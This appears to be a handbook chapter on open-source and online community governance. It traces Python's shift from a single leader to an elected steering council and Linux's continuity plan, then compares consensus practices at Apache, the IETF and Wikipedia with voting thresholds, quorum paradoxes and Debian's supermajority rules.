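Python's developers propose major changes in Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. Guido van Rossum handed some of the decisions to delegates, as Edge (2018) explains in *Python post-Guido*, although The Register's *Python creator Guido van Rossum sys.exit()s as language overlord* (2018) reports that he signed off each PEP personally. He also steered discussions long before ruling on them. Peters (2018), in *Transfer of power*, recalls him ending distracting side proposals by telling people to save their breath.

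PEP 572 was a proposal to let programmers assign a value to a name in the middle of a longer expression. The argument filled several enormous threads on two mailing lists, and people kept raising the same objections even after the PEP's authors had answered them. Two polls went against the proposal, but Van Rossum, who had become a co-author towards the end, accepted it.

Van Rossum resigned on 12 July 2018. In *Transfer of power*, van Rossum (2018) wrote that he didn't want to go through another such battle only to "find that so many people despise my decisions". He was tired, and mentioned his age and health. He named no successor and left the developers to work out a system. He wasn't worried about routine decisions, but thought the important questions were how to decide PEPs and how to admit new core developers, the trusted volunteers who maintain Python.

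The handbook's claim that even dictatorships are democracies "when it comes to important decisions" fits this episode poorly. Mailing-list polls count only the people who choose to answer, so they may not reflect the whole community, but van Rossum clearly did not give in to the pressure, which wore him out instead.

Victor Stinner, a core developer, suggested voting on every PEP. His colleague Brett Cannon feared the language would then lose its consistent design, and preferred another dictator or a group of three. Łukasz Langa replied that a company could take over a group of three by employing two of its members. Some hoped van Rossum would choose between the models, but he wanted no part in the decision.

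The developers therefore had to choose a procedure without already having one. Those at an in-person meeting settled on instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the options and the count eliminates the weakest one at a time. *Python gets a new governance model* (Edge, 2018) quotes the developer Nathaniel Smith objecting to colleagues who resolved such disagreements "by pure fiat". A poll on the voting method followed. In the thread *If you care about the voting method, please vote ;-)* (Peters, 2018), Stinner reported that 25 of the 65 core developers with forum accounts had voted. The voters clearly favoured a Condorcet method, which compares the options in pairs and picks the one that beats every other. Cannon changed the rules accordingly, and one developer who had skipped the poll complained that nobody had said it would count. Cannon recounts in *An update on Python's governance*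 that the developers also couldn't agree on who was "active" enough to vote, so they let every core developer vote.

Seven models reached the ballot, along with the option of further discussion. Of the 94 eligible developers, 62 voted. The official results from Python (2018) show the steering council model, PEP 8016, beating all its rivals:

| Rival option, in final order | Preferred the steering council | Preferred the rival |
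|---|---|---|
| Community governance (PEP 8012) | 40 | 22 |
| Trio of leaders (PEP 8011) | 37 | 20 |
| Organization of the Python community (PEP 8015) | 41 | 18 |
| Commons governance (PEP 8014) | 50 | 9 |
| Technical leader (PEP 8010) | 44 | 15 |
| External council (PEP 8013) | 55 | 6 |
| Further discussion | 57 | 4 |

The technical leader model would have kept a single decider, while community governance would have had no central authority. Voters preferred community governance to a new leader by 40 to 20, but preferred a new leader to further discussion by 43 to 18. The least popular model, *PEP 8013*, would have given final decisions to outsiders and barred core developers from the council.

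The vote rejected finding another van Rossum, but not necessarily having a single leader. In one of the first replies to his resignation, someone wrote that there was no clear person to take his place, and the handbook recommends group rule in that situation. The handbook also argues that projects rarely return to a dictator after leaving one, because everyone except the new leader would be voting to reduce their own influence.

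Python's *PEP 13* (2018) sets out the current system. The core team elects a council of five after each feature release, with no limit on the number of terms. The council can accept or reject PEPs and delegate its powers, but should seek consensus first and act as a final court of appeal. It decides by majority vote, not counting abstentions, and members with a conflict of interest must abstain. No more than two members may work for the same employer, a rule that addresses Langa's worry. The council can't change PEP 13 itself, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast by the core team.

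The core team can also dismiss one council member or all five. A core team member calls for a vote of no confidence, and another must second it within a week. The vote lasts two weeks and needs the support of two-thirds of those voting. PEP 13 sets no quorum, so if only nine people voted, six could dissolve the council. After dismissing the whole council, the core team elects a new one, but if it removes only one member, the remaining four may choose the replacement.

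Python's Steering Council for the 2026 term consists of Barry Warsaw, Donghee Na, Pablo Galindo Salgado, Savannah Ostrowski and Thomas Wouters. Voters gave each candidate between zero and five stars, a system Python used for the first time in this election (Durbin, 2025, *PEP 8107*). *Steering Council election* (hugovk, 2025) counts six candidates for the five seats, down from ten in 2020 and 2021. The candidate who lost had served for four years (hugovk, *Steering Council results*). Python's newer Packaging Council attracted more candidates. *Announcing the Packaging Council Election Candidates for 2026!* (Gedam, 2026) lists 17 nominees for its first five seats. Its terms will overlap, so roughly half the members change each year, whereas voters can replace the whole Steering Council at once.

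Van Rossum sat on the first Steering Council, which made the change more gradual, according to the case study *Python*. MEDLab's version adds that Python has kept working well and that no later debate has become as heated as the one over PEP 572, perhaps because five people can handle more conflict than one. The council may have helped, but PEP 572 was probably the worst dispute in Python's history, so calmer years were likely under almost any system.

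### Linux plans for losing its founder

The Python project took just over five months to choose a new governance model, and one developer proposed postponing major changes to the language in the meantime. A gap that long would be harder for Linux developers to manage, because they release a new kernel every two or three months and all changes end up in one repository. In January 2026, Williams submitted a plan (*Documentation*, 2026) for what to do if the people in charge of that repository become unable or unwilling to continue.

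Under *Linux kernel project continuity*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, a meeting of leading kernel developers, has 72 hours to open a discussion with the people invited to it. If the organiser can't, the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board does so instead. The invitees and the board then meet as soon as possible, and within two weeks a representative announces what will happen next. Torvalds (2026) replied that it would look better if he committed the document himself than if it came through the usual chain of maintainers.

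Williams accurately calls it "a plan for a plan". It names the deciders and sets a deadline, but it doesn't name a successor or explain how the meeting should decide if participants are split. It also doesn't specify who determines that Torvalds is unable to continue. If most maintainers wanted to replace Torvalds while he was still willing and able to carry on, the plan would give them no way to do so.

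### Signs of trouble

A queue of requests is the easiest sign of an overloaded leader to measure. If 12 requests a week need the leader's approval and the leader handles 10, 104 will be waiting after a year. Members can also check how long the oldest request has waited. Handing a whole area to a deputy helps more than handing over single cases, because the leader no longer has to read each case first.

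A leader can burn out even without a visible backlog. Neil Schemenauer, another Python developer, pointed out after the resignation that a poorly thought-out comment takes its author very little effort, but hundreds of people spend time reading it. A leader who must rule on the outcome can't easily skip any of the discussion. When the same person keeps answering the same objections, the community should limit the discussion or appoint someone else to summarise it.

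Unexplained reversals make both problems worse. If the founder of the chat community restores posts that moderators removed and gives no reason, the moderators can't tell what they did wrong. The cautious ones will start asking the founder before they remove anything, which makes the queue longer.

The last sign is *no plan for absence*. A two-week holiday is an easy test, since whatever stops while the leader is away depends on that one person. The core developer Mariatta Wijaya, replying in *Transfer of power* (2018), passed on advice from a talk about succession, which was to identify the critical roles, split up the large ones, let successors learn alongside the current leader, and document everything. Wijaya also asked van Rossum to stay in charge until successors were ready, but he had already given himself what he called a permanent vacation.

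## Deciding by consensus

Objections carry far more weight under consensus than under a single leader, who can go ahead even when most members object. In the strictest form of consensus, one member can block what everyone else wants. People use the word "consensus" for at least four different rules, and the weight of an objection depends on which one a community follows.

Suppose the chat community of 200 members is deciding whether to let members advertise their own work on Fridays. Of the 40 people who respond, 31 support the change, 6 dislike it but can live with it, and 3 object.

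| What "consensus" means | The proposal passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every decider votes yes | Fails |
| Consent | Nobody sustains an objection | Fails unless all three objectors relent |
| A closer's judgement | The closer finds that the arguments favour it | Depends on the arguments |
| A very high threshold | At least 90% vote yes | Passes with 31 of 34, fails with 31 of 40 |

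The result in the last row depends on whether the six lukewarm members count as abstaining. The 160 members who said nothing block the proposal under unanimity but not under consent. Recruiting another 100 supporters would carry the proposal past a 90% threshold, but it wouldn't remove a sustained objection and shouldn't sway a closer who is weighing reasons.

Communities also mix these rules, as Wikipedia does when it selects administrators by discussion and a high share of support. DataLad, a project that makes software for managing research data, defines its rules separately, and its *Decision making process* lists lazy consensus, consensus approval, unanimous consensus and a two-thirds majority. Its "unanimous consensus" requires every binding vote cast to be a yes, so a member can block a proposal by formally abstaining but not by failing to vote.

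### A consensus round

A round starts with an exactly worded proposal, such as a rule allowing adverts. Members discuss it for, say, a week. One worries that adverts will swamp the main channel, and another that strangers will join only to sell things. The proposer amends the text to allow adverts only in a separate channel and only from people who joined at least a month ago. The facilitator, who runs the discussion, posts the new wording and asks each member to support it, stand aside or block it.

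A member who disagrees with a proposal can stand aside and let the group proceed, or block it if they believe the group should not proceed at all. A blocked proposal goes back for more discussion and amendment, or lapses. The number of members who stand aside is worth recording, because if 25 of 40 do so, the proposal passes but few members may be willing to help enforce it.

The facilitator's wording can change the result. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives an example from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose working groups write technical standards for the internet. A chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. The chair then asks the same about format B, even more object, and the group seems deadlocked. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then asking for reasons. People who merely prefer B have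 less reason to speak up, and the group can examine the remaining objections.

Members may leave a discussion with different ideas of what they agreed on. At the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, the person who started a discussion customarily posts a summary once consensus seems to have formed, so that others can correct it.

### Apache: silence, votes and vetoes

Most consensus decisions are too small for a full round. Apache developers make many of them by "lazy consensus", in which silence counts as assent, as it does in a do-ocracy. A developer might post a bug fix and say that it will go in after three days if nobody objects. The Apache Software Foundation recommends at least 72 hours for votes, so that people in every time zone can take part. Projects that require a review before any code change can't use lazy consensus for code changes.

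As in the Apache DB projects, a code change put to a formal vote needs three yes votes and no veto. A veto must have a technical reason, for example that the change opens a security hole or slows the program down. Only the person who cast a valid veto can withdraw it.

Apache allows vetoes only on code changes, although its projects describe their whole way of working as consensus. Procedural questions need only a simple majority. A release, or finished public version, needs at least three yes votes and more yes votes than no votes, and nobody can veto it. This makes sense because a developer can rework one faulty change while everyone else carries on, but a veto on a release would hold up the whole project.

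Voters can also use fractions to show how strongly they feel. A voter who really dislikes an idea but won't block it can stand aside by voting −0.9.

The Apache Software Foundation's general rules don't name anyone to judge whether the reason for a veto is good enough. Its *PMC Voting Procedures*, written for the Jakarta project, require anyone planning a veto to warn the others as early as possible, and then to work with them towards lifting it. As a last resort, the chair can declare a veto invalid. This power makes the requirement for a reason enforceable, but gives the chair the final word on the hardest cases.

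### The IETF: answering an objection without satisfying it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has participants but no members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Instead of voting, its working groups look for "rough consensus". A group's chair can declare rough consensus despite a continuing objection if the group has seriously considered the objection and has good reason not to act on it.

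Resnick imagines an engineer who objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y would be more elegant. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and think an untested design is too risky. They have answered the objection without accommodating it. The chair should explain this to the objector, who can appeal.

Two of Resnick's examples show how little the number of supporters is supposed to matter. In the first, 100 people say that a protocol is ready, but a few have pointed out that it will congest the network and nobody has replied to them, so there is no consensus. In the second, about five experts settle on a well-known algorithm over one colleague's objection. The colleague recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to post messages supporting a different algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets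 no answer. The chair may then declare a very rough consensus for the experts' choice.

Chairs at face-to-face meetings sometimes discourage people from counting heads by asking each side to hum. The hum helps the chair choose where to start. If option A gets the louder hum, the group begins with the objections to A, and may still drop it if one of them shows that A won't work. Some groups have tossed a coin to make that choice.

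Resnick describes how the IETF ought to decide, not always how it does. He complains that its decisions increasingly resemble votes and acknowledges that his account departs from an older rule that a group's "dominant view" prevails. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that he was proposing changes to IETF practice rather than clarifying it. Resnick calls the case of the 100 recruits probably the hardest a chair could face.

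His method suits engineering better than most questions in a chat community. Whether a protocol congests a network is a matter of fact, so a competent chair can tell whether anyone has answered that objection. If three members object that Friday adverts would spoil the atmosphere, the chair has no comparable test and may decide by personal taste.

### Wikipedia: a closer weighs the arguments

On the English-language Wikipedia, editors who can't settle a dispute can open a request for comment, or RfC. They post a question, which should be neutral, and add a tag. A bot then lists the request and notifies some of the editors who have volunteered to comment. After 30 days the bot removes the tag, unless someone extends the discussion. An editor who took no part may act as closer, reading the whole discussion and writing up the outcome.

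According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an essay by editors rather than an official policy, the person closing a discussion (the "closer") describes what the participants decided and doesn't make the decision. Editors call it a "supervote" when closers put their own view first. Closers should give more weight to arguments grounded in the site's policies, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. Numbers matter more when a policy needs interpreting. As a very rough guide, support between 30% and 70% usually means no consensus. For extremely contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators.

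It is hard for a closer to describe the consensus in a discussion without also deciding the outcome. If six of ten comments favour a change and the closer discounts four of them for misreading a policy, the closer has probably determined the result. Frequent closers don't fully agree on how much numbers matter. In interviews reported in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019), six of ten said that requests for comment (RfCs) are not votes, while two said that the majority still matters.

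### Requests that nobody closes

The interviews were part of a study led by Jane Im, with Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger. The data, released as *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018), cover 7,316 requests from 2011 to 2017, of which the team could classify 7,087. Closers wrote a statement for 4,086 of these (58%), and editors ended 672 (9%) informally by removing the tag. The remaining 2,329 (33%) went stale, meaning that the bot removed the tag and nobody closed the discussion.

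A request can count as stale even if the dispute was resolved, because the bot removes the tag when everyone agrees and goes back to editing. The researchers read 40 requests without a formal close and found an obvious consensus in four, two of which the bot had ended. Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ* says that most results are clear to the participants and that only a minority of requests get a closing statement. In the dataset, however, 58% got one, so the FAQ is a weak guide to the numbers. The share of disputes left unresolved is probably below a third, but nobody has measured how far below.

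Many of the problems began with how the question was asked. In 22 of the 40 requests, participants had commented on the request itself. Fourteen of those had problems caused by the initiator, such as vague or biased wording, and four had excessive bickering. Of the ten closers interviewed, six cited discussions too complicated to understand as a further reason, and six cited subjects they didn't know well enough. Three left the angriest disputes to closers with more authority. One had closed a dispute between two factions, and people later used it as a reason to oppose that closer's candidacy for a role on the site.

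Few people close requests regularly. Of the 759 closers in the data, 57% had closed only one request, while the busiest had closed 352. When a request did get a closing statement, it came an average of nearly 17 days after the last comment.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale. Long discussions with deep chains of replies were more likely to go stale, and those with experienced participants were less likely to. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always guessing that a request would not go stale, so the 61 features it used don't capture most of what determines the outcome. In MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Robert Kraut, who studies how people interact online, says the reasons for failure matter more than the headline figure.

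This problem has occurred on more than one site and in more than one period. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that some discussions on Wikidata, a shared database that volunteers edit, sit inactive for long periods. It remains unclear how editors decide whether to close them.

*Who Decides What Stays and Why?* (Gao and Ji, 2026) analysed all 47,030 discussions about deleting articles on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. In 2023, one administrator, Shizhao, made 89.9% of the substantive decisions, at about 17 a day. Among 5,920 cases with at least two identifiable votes, closers overruled the majority in 4% to 13% of cases each year. The two busiest closers, Shizhao and Manchiu, did so about equally often, but Shizhao usually deleted articles that editors had voted to keep, while Manchiu more often kept articles that editors had voted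 to delete. This doesn't prove that either was biased, because closers may choose different kinds of case. A quarter of the deletions had no stated reason, which makes those decisions difficult to check.

Deletion discussions are smaller than requests for comment (RfCs), with a median of two participants, and only an administrator can delete a page. Despite these differences, a community that relies on closers should count how many it has, because a community with only one closer has a single decision-maker who consults people first.

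### The arithmetic of blocking

Systems that let any member block a proposal avoid this dependence on closers, but proposals become harder to pass as membership grows. Suppose each member independently blocks a proposal with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* members blocks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, a proposal survives with probability 0.82 among 10 members, 0.36 among 50 and 0.02 among 200. For proposals to survive as often among 200 members as among 10, each member could block only about one proposal in a thousand.

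Communities can make blocking harder by requiring a valid reason, which here disqualifies half of all blocks, or by requiring a second objector. If two people must object, a proposal passes when nobody blocks it or only one person does, so its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Rule | 10 members | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any block stops the proposal | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
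| Blocks need a valid reason | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Two members must block | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Two members must block with valid reasons | Over 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Either change makes consensus workable in a group of ten, where a lone objector was the main danger, but does little for a group of 200, where an average proposal would draw four blocks. Requiring a second objector also does little to stop two friends who always back each other, and it prevents the one member who has noticed a real flaw from blocking the proposal if they can't persuade anyone else.

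An expiry date turns some vetoes into delays. Suppose a block lapses after two weeks unless its author renews it, and half of all blockers don't. As many proposals then survive as when half the blocks lack a valid reason, though some pass two weeks late. The community could instead send a blocked proposal to a vote after two weeks. One person could then no longer stop it permanently, but supporters who expect to win the vote would have less reason to compromise.

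All these figures assume that members object independently, which they rarely do, because objections cluster on bad proposals. Suppose nobody minds nine proposals in ten, and each member has a 20% chance of blocking the tenth. The average chance that a member blocks a proposal is still 2%, but about 90% of proposals now pass in a community of 200. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates how often proposals are blocked in a community whose members share the same goals. It is more accurate where people block for private reasons, such as an old quarrel with the proposer.

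The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* says that letting a single vote block a change doesn't cause gridlock, even though it looks as if it would. That is plausible for code, because usually only members of a project's management committee cast binding votes, and they must give technical reasons for a veto. It doesn't show that a chat server could give each of its 200 members a veto.

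### Whether the agreement is worth the effort

Consensus can improve a proposal because objectors have to explain themselves and supporters have to listen. If the Friday adverts had gone straight to a majority vote, the supporters would have won by at least 31 to nine and wouldn't have needed to move the adverts to their own channel. Consensus also protects minorities, since a majority can't impose a change that would drive a few members out. And people may carry out a decision more willingly if they helped to shape it. This matters among volunteers, because nobody can make a moderator spend Friday evening checking adverts.

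Resnick adds that voting does lasting harm because once a group settles one dispute by majority, people take sides sooner in the next and become less willing to change their positions. This claim is reasonable but unproven, since he bases it on experience at the IETF rather than on a comparison of similar groups under different rules.

However, consensus favours whatever is already in place. If 199 members want to drop an old rule and one blocks the change, the rule survives even though it could not win approval today. Defenders can reply that a block also stops bad changes, and that a community can give new rules an end date. If a rule lapses after a year unless members renew it by consensus, a block ends the rule instead of preserving it. But a community that treated every rule this way would spend much of its time on renewals.

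Consensus also favors persistence, because a member with free evenings can repeat the same objection until everyone else gives up. Resnick advises the chair to keep track of open issues, so that repeating an answered objection achieves nothing and an unanswered one stays open even if the person who raised it has left. This is good advice for a group with a capable chair, but three of the closers told Im's team that the bickering on Wikipedia drives away the people who might do that job.

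Silence is hard to interpret, because a member who doesn't respond within 72 hours may agree, be on holiday, or be afraid to speak. Resnick says it is absurd to declare consensus on a proposal that nobody objects to but nobody actively thinks is right. Lazy consensus is still sensible for a bug fix that anyone can undo later. For a new moderator or a change to the rules, a community should also require some explicit support, as Apache does with its three yes votes.

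False consensus is a failure in which a group appears to agree but its members privately don't. Five moderators might unanimously appoint a nominee whom each thinks unsuitable, because each assumes the other four approve. Strict unanimity makes this more likely, because a single objection holds up the whole group. Resnick describes two related problems. Sometimes objectors give in, and sometimes two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, so both proposals go through with their flaws.

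A facilitator can reduce the risk by asking for concerns before asking for support, and by treating standing aside as a normal response. Collecting answers privately also helps, partly because it stops early answers from swaying later ones. But private answers hide the reasons others need to improve the proposal. The five moderators could avoid this by sending their concerns to the facilitator, who posts them without names before anyone responds.

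## Setting the threshold and quorum for a vote of all members

A community that decides by counting votes doesn't have to judge whether an objection is good enough, but its members must agree beforehand how many yes votes are enough and how many people have to take part. Under a *simple majority*, a proposal passes if yes votes outnumber no votes. A *supermajority* is any higher threshold, such as two-thirds or three-quarters.

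A two-thirds threshold is incomplete until the community specifies two-thirds of what. Suppose the chat community puts the Friday adverts to a vote of its 200 members. Sixty vote yes, 30 vote no, 10 abstain and 100 don't respond.

| Denominator | Yes share | More than half needed | Two-thirds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and no votes (90) | 66.7% | Passes | Passes |
| Votes including abstentions (100) | 60% | Passes | Fails |
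| All members (200) | 30% | Fails | Fails |

A vote of 60 to 30 is exactly two to one, so whether it meets a 2:1 requirement depends on whether the rule says "at least" or "more than". The developers of the Debian operating system used to require more than the stated ratio. Debian's *General Resolution* of 2015 changed this to "greater or equal", so an exact two-to-one vote is now enough.

*Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes four denominators for a voting threshold: all seats, the seats currently filled, the members present, and the members who don't abstain. The difference between all seats and filled seats matters online because people rarely close accounts they have stopped using. If 80 of 200 members haven't logged in for a year, a majority of all members requires 101 votes, which is 84% of the 120 who might vote. A forum that anyone can join without registering has no membership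 list, so it can only count the people who take part.

The result of a vote can depend on whether abstentions count toward the total. In Wikipedia's administrator elections, voters mark each candidate "support", "oppose" or "abstain", and a candidate needs 70% of the support and oppose votes combined. Wikipedia's *Administrator elections/July 2025* gives the full counts for 541 ballots. Nine candidates won, but none would have reached 70% if abstentions had counted, because even the most popular candidate had the support of 69% of all ballots. The winner with the lowest share had 260 votes in support, 100 against and 181 abstentions, which is 72% of the votes that counted but 48% of all ballots. Leaving out abstentions makes sense here, because few voters can know all 16 candidates well enough to judge them.

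### What is special about a simple majority

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only one rule for choosing between two options meets all of these conditions:

- *Decisiveness.* For every combination of yes votes, no votes and abstentions, the rule gives one answer: yes, no or a tie.
- *Anonymity.* Only the number of votes on each side matters. If Ana and Ben swap ballots, the result stays the same.
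- *Neutrality.* The rule treats both options alike. If every yes voter switched to no and every no voter to yes, the result would reverse.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If yes is winning or tied and one more person moves towards yes, then yes wins. The same holds for no.

That rule is simple majority, and the proof is short. By anonymity, the result depends only on the counts. If 30 people vote yes and 30 vote no, swapping everyone's vote leaves the counts unchanged, so the result must stay the same. But by neutrality, the swap must also reverse the result. Only a tie satisfies both, so equal counts must give a tie. If 30 abstainers then switch to yes one at a time, positive responsiveness means that the first switch makes yes win and the rest keep it winning. So a vote of 60 to 30 must pass, and the same argument applies to any vote with more yes than no.

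Requiring a supermajority violates neutrality. With a 60% threshold, a proposal fails if 55 people vote yes and 45 vote no, and it also fails if they all switch sides. Requiring a majority of all members violates neutrality too, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. A community could keep neutrality by declaring a tie whenever neither side reaches 60%, but one more vote would often not break the tie, which violates positive responsiveness. A tie would also leave the question undecided, so members still wouldn't know, for example, whether they may post adverts on Friday.

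Breaking ties also means giving up some neutrality or anonymity. Under Debian (2022), the project's current constitution, an option that only ties with "None of the above" fails, which departs slightly from neutrality. If several other options tie, the project leader chooses between them, which departs from anonymity.

### Choosing how much more than half

May's theorem doesn't show that a community should want neutrality. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked instead which threshold a self-interested member would choose before knowing what proposals would come up or which side they would take. Suppose each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. Rae argued, and Michael Taylor proved the same year, that majority rule then gives a member the best chance of getting the result they want. Majority rule gives the larger side its way, so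 no other rule can satisfy more people on average.

In a group of five, a member gets their way 69% of the time if a proposal needs three yes votes, 62.5% if it needs four and 53% if it needs all five.

The argument depends on every disappointment being equally bad. If an unwanted change hurts each opponent twice as much as a missed change hurts each supporter, passing a proposal does more good than harm only when supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one. If it hurts opponents three times as much, the ratio should be three to one, or 75% of the vote. A community that sets a 75% threshold is in effect using this last weighting, which might be realistic for giving someone the power to ban members, but hardly for renaming a channel.

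The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a simple majority has no special status as a voting threshold. As the threshold rises, members are less likely to suffer from a decision they opposed, but persuading enough people takes more time and bargaining. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching a decision. The figures below, in arbitrary units, are invented to show how this works for two of the chat community's decisions.

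| Yes votes needed, out of 200 | Cost of deciding | Cost of being outvoted: channel name | Total | Cost of being outvoted: advertising rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 200 | 201 |
| 101 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 50 | 70 |
| 134 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

With these numbers, the community should let one person name the channel and require a two-thirds majority of all members for the advertising rule. Nobody can measure such numbers precisely, but the approach explains why a community might sensibly use different thresholds for different decisions.

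Rae and other critics objected that the calculation leaves out the harm from proposals that fail. The table counts no harm from being outvoted under unanimity, although one member's vote can keep a bad rule in place, as a block can under consensus. A threshold of 134 also favours the status quo, because 67 members can keep a rule that 133 want to drop. If keeping a bad rule does as much harm as passing one, the Rae–Taylor result applies again and the best threshold is a simple majority.

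The better defence of a high threshold is that it lets members rely on the rules staying the same for a while. Suppose members vote 60 to 30 to allow adverts, and an opponent immediately proposes to ban them again. If the same 90 people vote, the ban needs 16 of the 60 supporters to change their minds under a simple majority, but 30 under a two-thirds majority. When opinion is evenly split, a simple majority can also reverse a rule every month, depending on who happens to be online.

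### How a quorum rewards staying away

If a threshold is based on votes cast, three members can pass a proposal while the other 197 are away. Communities prevent this by setting a quorum, usually a minimum number of votes of any kind. For example, the chat community could require 40 votes and 60% support.

If a vote has a quorum of 40 members, a proposal with 39 votes in favor and none against fails. If one opponent then votes no, the proposal meets the quorum and passes with 97.5% support, so the opponent could have blocked it by not voting.

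This can happen whenever a proposal has between 24 and 39 supporters:

| Yes votes | The proposal passes if the number of no votes is |
|---|---|
| 23 or fewer | Never passes |
| 24 | Exactly 16 |
| 30 | 10 to 20 |
| 39 | 1 to 26 |
| 40 | 0 to 26 |

Suppose a proposal needs at least 40 votes cast and 60% support to pass. If 30 supporters and 15 opponents all vote, it passes with two-thirds of the vote. If six of the opponents stay away, only 39 people vote and it fails, but one more supporter's vote would defeat the boycott. If there are 21 opponents, however, they can block the proposal by voting no, because support falls below 60%. Opponents therefore have to guess how many supporters will vote before deciding whether to vote themselves.

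Voting theorists call this a no-show paradox. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) quotes a definition in which a group of like-minded voters does better by abstaining than by voting its preferences. The paper covers ranked ballots, but a participation quorum produces the same effect in a yes-or-no vote.

*Measuring social consensus* points out that a quorum can require either a minimum number of people present or a minimum number who don't abstain. In a week-long online vote, the closest equivalent to being present is casting a ballot, even an abstention. If 39 members vote yes and one abstains, the proposal meets a quorum of 40 under the first definition but not under the second. Counting abstentions lets members help meet the quorum without choosing a side, but opponents can still defeat the proposal by not voting.

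A no vote can help a proposal pass even when a program applies the rule. In one open-source project, a program accepts a change to the code if at least 20 people vote, at least 80% of them vote yes (ignoring abstentions), and 120 hours have passed since the last edit. If only 19 people have voted, all of them yes, one no vote would complete the quorum and let the change pass. Otherwise, the 80% threshold gives each no vote the weight of four yes votes.

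### Counting supporters instead of voters

A community can avoid the paradox by requiring a minimum number of yes votes. An extra no vote then can't help a proposal pass, so opponents have no reason to stay away. The table compares this rule with other options. All of them keep the 60% threshold except the last, which requires a majority of all 200 members.

| Requirement | 5 yes, 0 no | 39 yes, 0 no | 39 yes, 1 no | 45 yes, 5 no |
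|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 votes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| No quorum | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least 24 yes votes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least 40 yes votes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| More than half of all members | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The participation quorum is the only rule under which a proposal fails at 39 to 0 but passes at 39 to 1. The minimum of 24 yes votes is the smallest number that could have passed a proposal under the old rule (60% of 40), so a community can switch to it without making anything harder to pass. The drawback is that 24 members, or 12% of the community, can pass a proposal that nobody else notices. A longer notice period would help, and so would a higher minimum, but requiring yes votes from a majority of all members is usually too much for a community of volunteers. With the turnout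 of 90 in the adverts example, no proposal could meet that requirement even if everyone who voted agreed.

Debian requires each option in a vote to have a minimum number of supporters, which grows with the size of the project. Its developers vote on ranked ballots that always include "None of the above". An option stays in the count only if at least 1.5√*N* voters rank it above "None of the above", where *N* is the number of developers. Opponents who rank the option below "None of the above" don't count toward this minimum.

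For 200 members, the formula gives 21.2, so an option needs 22 supporters. For 800 members, it gives 42.4. When membership quadruples, the required number of supporters only doubles, which suits volunteer projects if the share of members who vote falls as a project grows. In April 2026, Sruthi Chandran was the only candidate for project leader. 289 voters preferred Chandran to "None of the above", and 50 preferred "None of the above" (Debian, 2026). The minimum was 48.35, which implies 1,039 developers. Chandran easily passed, but had the support of only 28% of all developers and would have lost under a rule that required more than half of them.

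Debian applies its supermajorities separately from this minimum. An ordinary option must beat "None of the above" by a simple majority. Developers need a 2:1 majority to override the Technical Committee, a body of up to eight people that settles technical disputes, and 3:1 to amend the constitution or replace the documents that state the project's basic principles. The committee needs 3:1 to overrule a developer about that developer's own work. With 339 people voting, a 3:1 majority takes 255 supporters, so the minimum of 48.35 only matters when turnout is very low.

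Loomio, a website where groups discuss and vote on proposals, added settings for a quorum and a required vote share in September 2025, according to Guthrie, in *Feature feedback request*. One organisation replied that it requires a quorum and allows no more than 1% of voters to register a "concern". If fewer than 100 people vote, a single concern is more than 1%, so every voter has a veto. Opponents of a proposal then have no reason to boycott the vote, because any one of them can block the proposal by taking part. With exactly 100 voters, blocking it takes two concerns.

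### How Wikipedia chooses administrators

The English-language Wikipedia has two processes for choosing administrators, the editors who can delete pages and block other editors. Only one process leaves borderline cases to someone's judgement.

In the older process, a request for adminship, editors spend at least seven days commenting in support, in opposition or as neutral. A bureaucrat, an editor with the power to appoint administrators, then decides whether there is a consensus. According to Wikipedia's requests for adminship page, most candidates with more than 75% support pass and almost all those below 65% fail. Between these figures, bureaucrats have discretion and look at the strength of the arguments. Neutral comments don't count towards the percentage, though bureaucrats may consider what they say. One candidate in February 2024 had 215 comments in support, 63 against and 13 neutral,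 which is 77% support. Counting the neutral comments would have lowered this to 74%, inside the discretionary range.

Editors have been reluctant to change this range. Wikipedia's *2015 administrator election reform/Phase II/RfC* records a vote of 74 to 30 for extending it down to 65% and a vote of 44 to 21 against extending it to 60%. Nobody supported abolishing the range. Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/2024 review* lists further rejected proposals to abolish it or lower its top to 70%.

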